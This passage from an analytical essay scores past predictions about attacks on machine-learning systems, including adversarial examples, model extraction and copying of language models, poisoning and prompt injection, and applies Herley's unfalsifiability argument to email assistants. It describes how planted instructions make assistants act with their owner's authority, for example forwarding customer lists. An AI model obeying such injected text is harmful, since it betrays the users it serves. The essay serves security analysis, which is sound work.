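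The critique has held up. The road-sign attacks that these papers discuss are researchers' demonstrations, including one in which projected images of signs and pedestrians made a car stop or leave its lane. The Gmail malware study belongs with spam and malware in the table above, even though it needed changes to only 13 bytes. The attacker's file only has to keep working and get past the scanner, and nobody compares it with an original. One realistic attack that required an unnoticeable change to a given input would refute Gilmer and colleagues' claim, which makes it easier to disprove than most claims in this field.

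### Model extraction and the copying of language models

Researchers had studied how to learn about a model from its answers well before 2016. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues explained that an attacker who knew the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes to work out the state of the model. But they assumed the attacker wanted to find an intrusion that the detector would permit, and did not consider someone who wanted the model itself.

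In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers could copy models behind commercial prediction services. Some were simple models such as logistic regression, which has d + 1 parameters for d features. Each answer that includes an exact confidence score gives one linear equation in those parameters, so a customer can recover the whole model from about d + 1 suitable queries.

Ten years later, AI companies complained that others were copying their language models on a large scale. The class of attack is the same, since the copier needs only ordinary access and trains another model on the answers. But the copier now gets a model that behaves similarly instead of recovering the original, because a large language model has billions of parameters and usually returns only text. The likely attacker has also changed, from a customer avoiding a fee to a rival developer.

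A company's complaint is weaker evidence than an independent investigation, because the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors and outsiders cannot see its records. Heavy use by an ordinary business may also look like copying. Even so, the prediction was right about the entry point and the method. It would have been hard to predict in 2016 that a single general-purpose model's answers would become valuable training material for almost any task.

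### Prompt injection before it had a name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed publicly that users could override a developer's instructions to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, by typing new ones. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection. Early in 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues analysed indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications. They also described injections that persist in an assistant's memory or spread by email, which anticipated much of the later work on memory poisoning and worms.

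Earlier taxonomies did not name prompt injection, but their categories were broad enough to cover part of it. Under the 2006 scheme, it would count as exploratory because it does not interfere with training. Biggio and Roli would place it among attacks on a trained model. However, their framework covers only supervised learning, where the attacker wants a wrong label, so it does not cover an attack that makes an assistant forward a customer list, which involves no mislabeling.

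In the adversarial-example literature, Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. This definition covers a planted instruction, but they then assume that the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, which excludes it. They add that if an attacker could reach the same goal more easily without a labelling error, that would be a sign that this kind of research had missed something important.

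The example from Gilmer and colleagues that came closest to prompt injection involved voice assistants. A television advertisement or a voicemail contains sounds that an Amazon Echo interprets as a command to buy something or unlock a security system. As in indirect prompt injection, an outsider's material reaches the assistant through the channel it uses for commands, and the assistant acts with its owner's authority. They doubted that the example was realistic, because the attack only works if the device does not confirm the command aloud. They also treated it mainly as a problem of disguising sound from a human listener.

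An analyst in 2018 could have generalised from this example by asking what would happen if an assistant took instructions in ordinary language and also read strangers' documents. Few products did both, so the analyst would have had to predict the product as well as the attack. If the chance of such a product within five years was 30%, and the chance of the attack given the product was 90%, the forecast should have been 27%. Publishing only the 27% would have hidden the more useful estimate, that the attack was 90% likely once the product existed.

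The sceptics missed the same change. In Dark Reading's article, Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos expected most attacks on models to be years away, because criminals still had easier methods that worked. His forecast was reasonable for attacks that need expertise in machine learning, but it did not account for prompt injection, which needs only a sentence in plain English.

### Scoring the 2018 report

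*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made broader predictions. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and dealt mainly with people using AI as a weapon, for example to write personalised phishing emails, but several of its claims concerned attacks on AI systems themselves.

| Claim or scenario | Best evidence since 2018 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
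| Attackers poison consumer models to damage them or plant backdoors | Laboratory demonstrations | Possible, with use unconfirmed |
| Attackers infer a remote model's parameters by querying it | Companies' complaints in 2026 | Late, and mostly copies of behaviour |
| Altered inputs such as stop signs cause self-driving cars to crash | Researchers' demonstrations | Possible, with no known criminal use |
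| One attack makes many identical systems fail together | Laboratory worms, and injections that work on several models | Demonstrated, but with agents where the report had imagined robots |
| Attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems become more typical | Thousands of injections on the web | Right in direction, but too vague to score |

Brundage and colleagues would consider these verdicts too harsh, since they wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen. They listed poisoning, adversarial examples and flaws in the goals of autonomous systems as unresolved weaknesses. The list doesn't include prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in text from an untrusted source. They also predicted that people would invent malicious uses nobody then foresaw, which was correct but gave defenders nothing specific to prepare for.

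The time limit is also unclear. The report covers technologies that existed in 2018 or were plausible within five years, but it sets no date for the attacks. In a University of Cambridge announcement, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described it as imagining the next five to ten years. The difference matters for the last claim in the table. In 2023, Carlini still counted "almost no 'real' attacks", so the claim looks weak if judged after five years. It looked much better by 2026, and the ten-year limit runs until 2028.

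### Warnings that prevent the attack

A prediction can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten image datasets about expired web domains, six added checks that would detect replaced pictures. If nobody poisons those six datasets, the warning may have worked, but a simple count of predictions would include it as a miss.

A forecaster can deal with this by giving separate probabilities for what happens with and without a fix. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of occurring if defenders do nothing and 5% if they act, and there is a 60% chance that they will act. The overall probability is

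0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19

A forecaster who announces 40% will seem to have exaggerated, even if all three estimates were right. Publishing the 40% and the 5% separately lets readers judge the forecast by what defenders did.

A forecaster can also use this reasoning to excuse any false alarm by claiming that the warning worked. Targets whose owners ignored the warning provide a way to test this claim. Four of the ten maintainers did not add the checks, and three large datasets released later also lacked them. If nobody attacks these seven datasets either, the checks probably do not explain why nobody attacked the other six. This comparison is better evidence than the forecaster's claim, but it is imperfect because attackers may lose interest once the most popular datasets are safe.

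Spammers sent large amounts of image spam in 2006 and 2007, and defenders eventually responded with classifiers that examined the pictures' visual features. Biggio and Roli report that the volume has since declined, though spammers kept inventing other tricks. Anyone who had extended the 2006 trend would have predicted too much image spam. It would also have been wrong to predict from the decline that spammers would stop trying to evade filters.

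### How hindsight improves the record

Poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection are well known partly because similar attacks later occurred. A historian who starts from known attacks and looks for earlier predictions of them will find mostly successes. If researchers describe 200 possible attacks and criminals eventually use ten of them, 5% of the predictions came true, but counting only those ten would give a success rate of 100%.

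Carlini's count of about 6,000 papers is the nearest thing this field has to a full list. Many of those papers propose defences or study attacks without claiming that anyone will use them, so the count can't be used to calculate a success rate for predictions. With so many papers to choose from, a historian can find an early one that resembles almost any new attack, especially if a category as broad as "exploratory" counts as a match.

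A fairer comparison uses a list of predictions fixed before anyone knows the results. The 2018 report can serve as such a list despite its vague wording, and so can the list of agent failures that Microsoft published in 2025. The scorer should also decide in advance how closely an event must match a prediction to count. For example, Tay confirms the 2006 warning about poisoning under a loose rule, but under a strict rule the question stays open until someone establishes what Tay learned.

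### Herley on claims that nobody can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that some security claims cannot be refuted even when they are perfectly clear. For example, the claim that someone will guess a six-character password is proved true on the day it happens, but no number of years without a correct guess can prove it false. Herley had used such a password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and someone could still have guessed it the next day.

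He then applies this to advice. Let Y be the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome. A break-in proves that a system is not in Y, but nobody can prove that a system belongs to Y, because it could always suffer a bad outcome later. Suppose an expert claims that an email assistant is insecure unless a person approves every payment. To refute this, someone would have to find an assistant that is in Y and has no such approval. Since nobody can identify any member of Y, no observation can refute the expert.

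The opposite claim, that approval is enough to keep an assistant secure, is easy to test because a single theft from an assistant with approval would refute it. Herley concludes that evidence can add defences to the list of things people must do but can never remove one, so the list keeps growing and includes measures that may achieve nothing. Saying that an attack "can" happen does not help either, because it only means that no defence has made the attack impossible.

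Herley says that his objection about time applies only to claims that specify no interval, so a forecast with a deadline avoids it. But a deadline alone does little to make a forecast testable. Herley's talk *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) quotes a ten-year prediction that the cryptographer Adi Shamir made in 2002: "Non-crypto security will remain a mess." The prediction came due in 2012, but it didn't specify what would count as a mess, so nobody could say with confidence that it had failed.

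| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Someone will steal money through an email assistant | Nothing |
| Attacks on email assistants will be a serious problem by the end of 2027 | Nothing that everyone would accept |
| Someone will steal at least $1 million through an email assistant by the end of 2027 | Complete knowledge of all such thefts |
| A court, a national cyber agency or the victim will publicly report such a theft by the end of 2027 | No report by that date |

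The third claim has a deadline and a threshold but is still hard to refute, because a firm may never learn that someone poisoned its model or worked out whose records were in the training data. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, which is reasonable for an emptied bank account but less so for these attacks. The forecaster therefore also has to name a source that will show whether the prediction came true.

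Even if the last claim fails, the forecaster can move the date to 2029 and still say that email assistants are insecure, because deadlines and thresholds make the prediction of an event testable but not the verdict of "insecure".

Herley recommends testing advice by stating the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference, then comparing people who use it with people who do not. For the email assistant, a provider could compare customers who require approval for payments with similar customers who don't. Finding no difference would count against the advice only if the groups were large enough and attackers had tried to attack them.

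The rarer the attack, the more assistants this comparison needs. Suppose one unprotected assistant in 1,000 suffers a theft each year and approval halves the rate. For the expected difference between two equal groups to reach twice its standard error, each group needs about 24,000 assistants for a year, which gives about 24 expected thefts in the unprotected group. For an attack that hits one user in a million each year, each group would need about 24 million. A large provider could run the first comparison, but hardly anyone could run the second, so advice about the rarest attacks will continue to rest on assumptions about what attackers can do.
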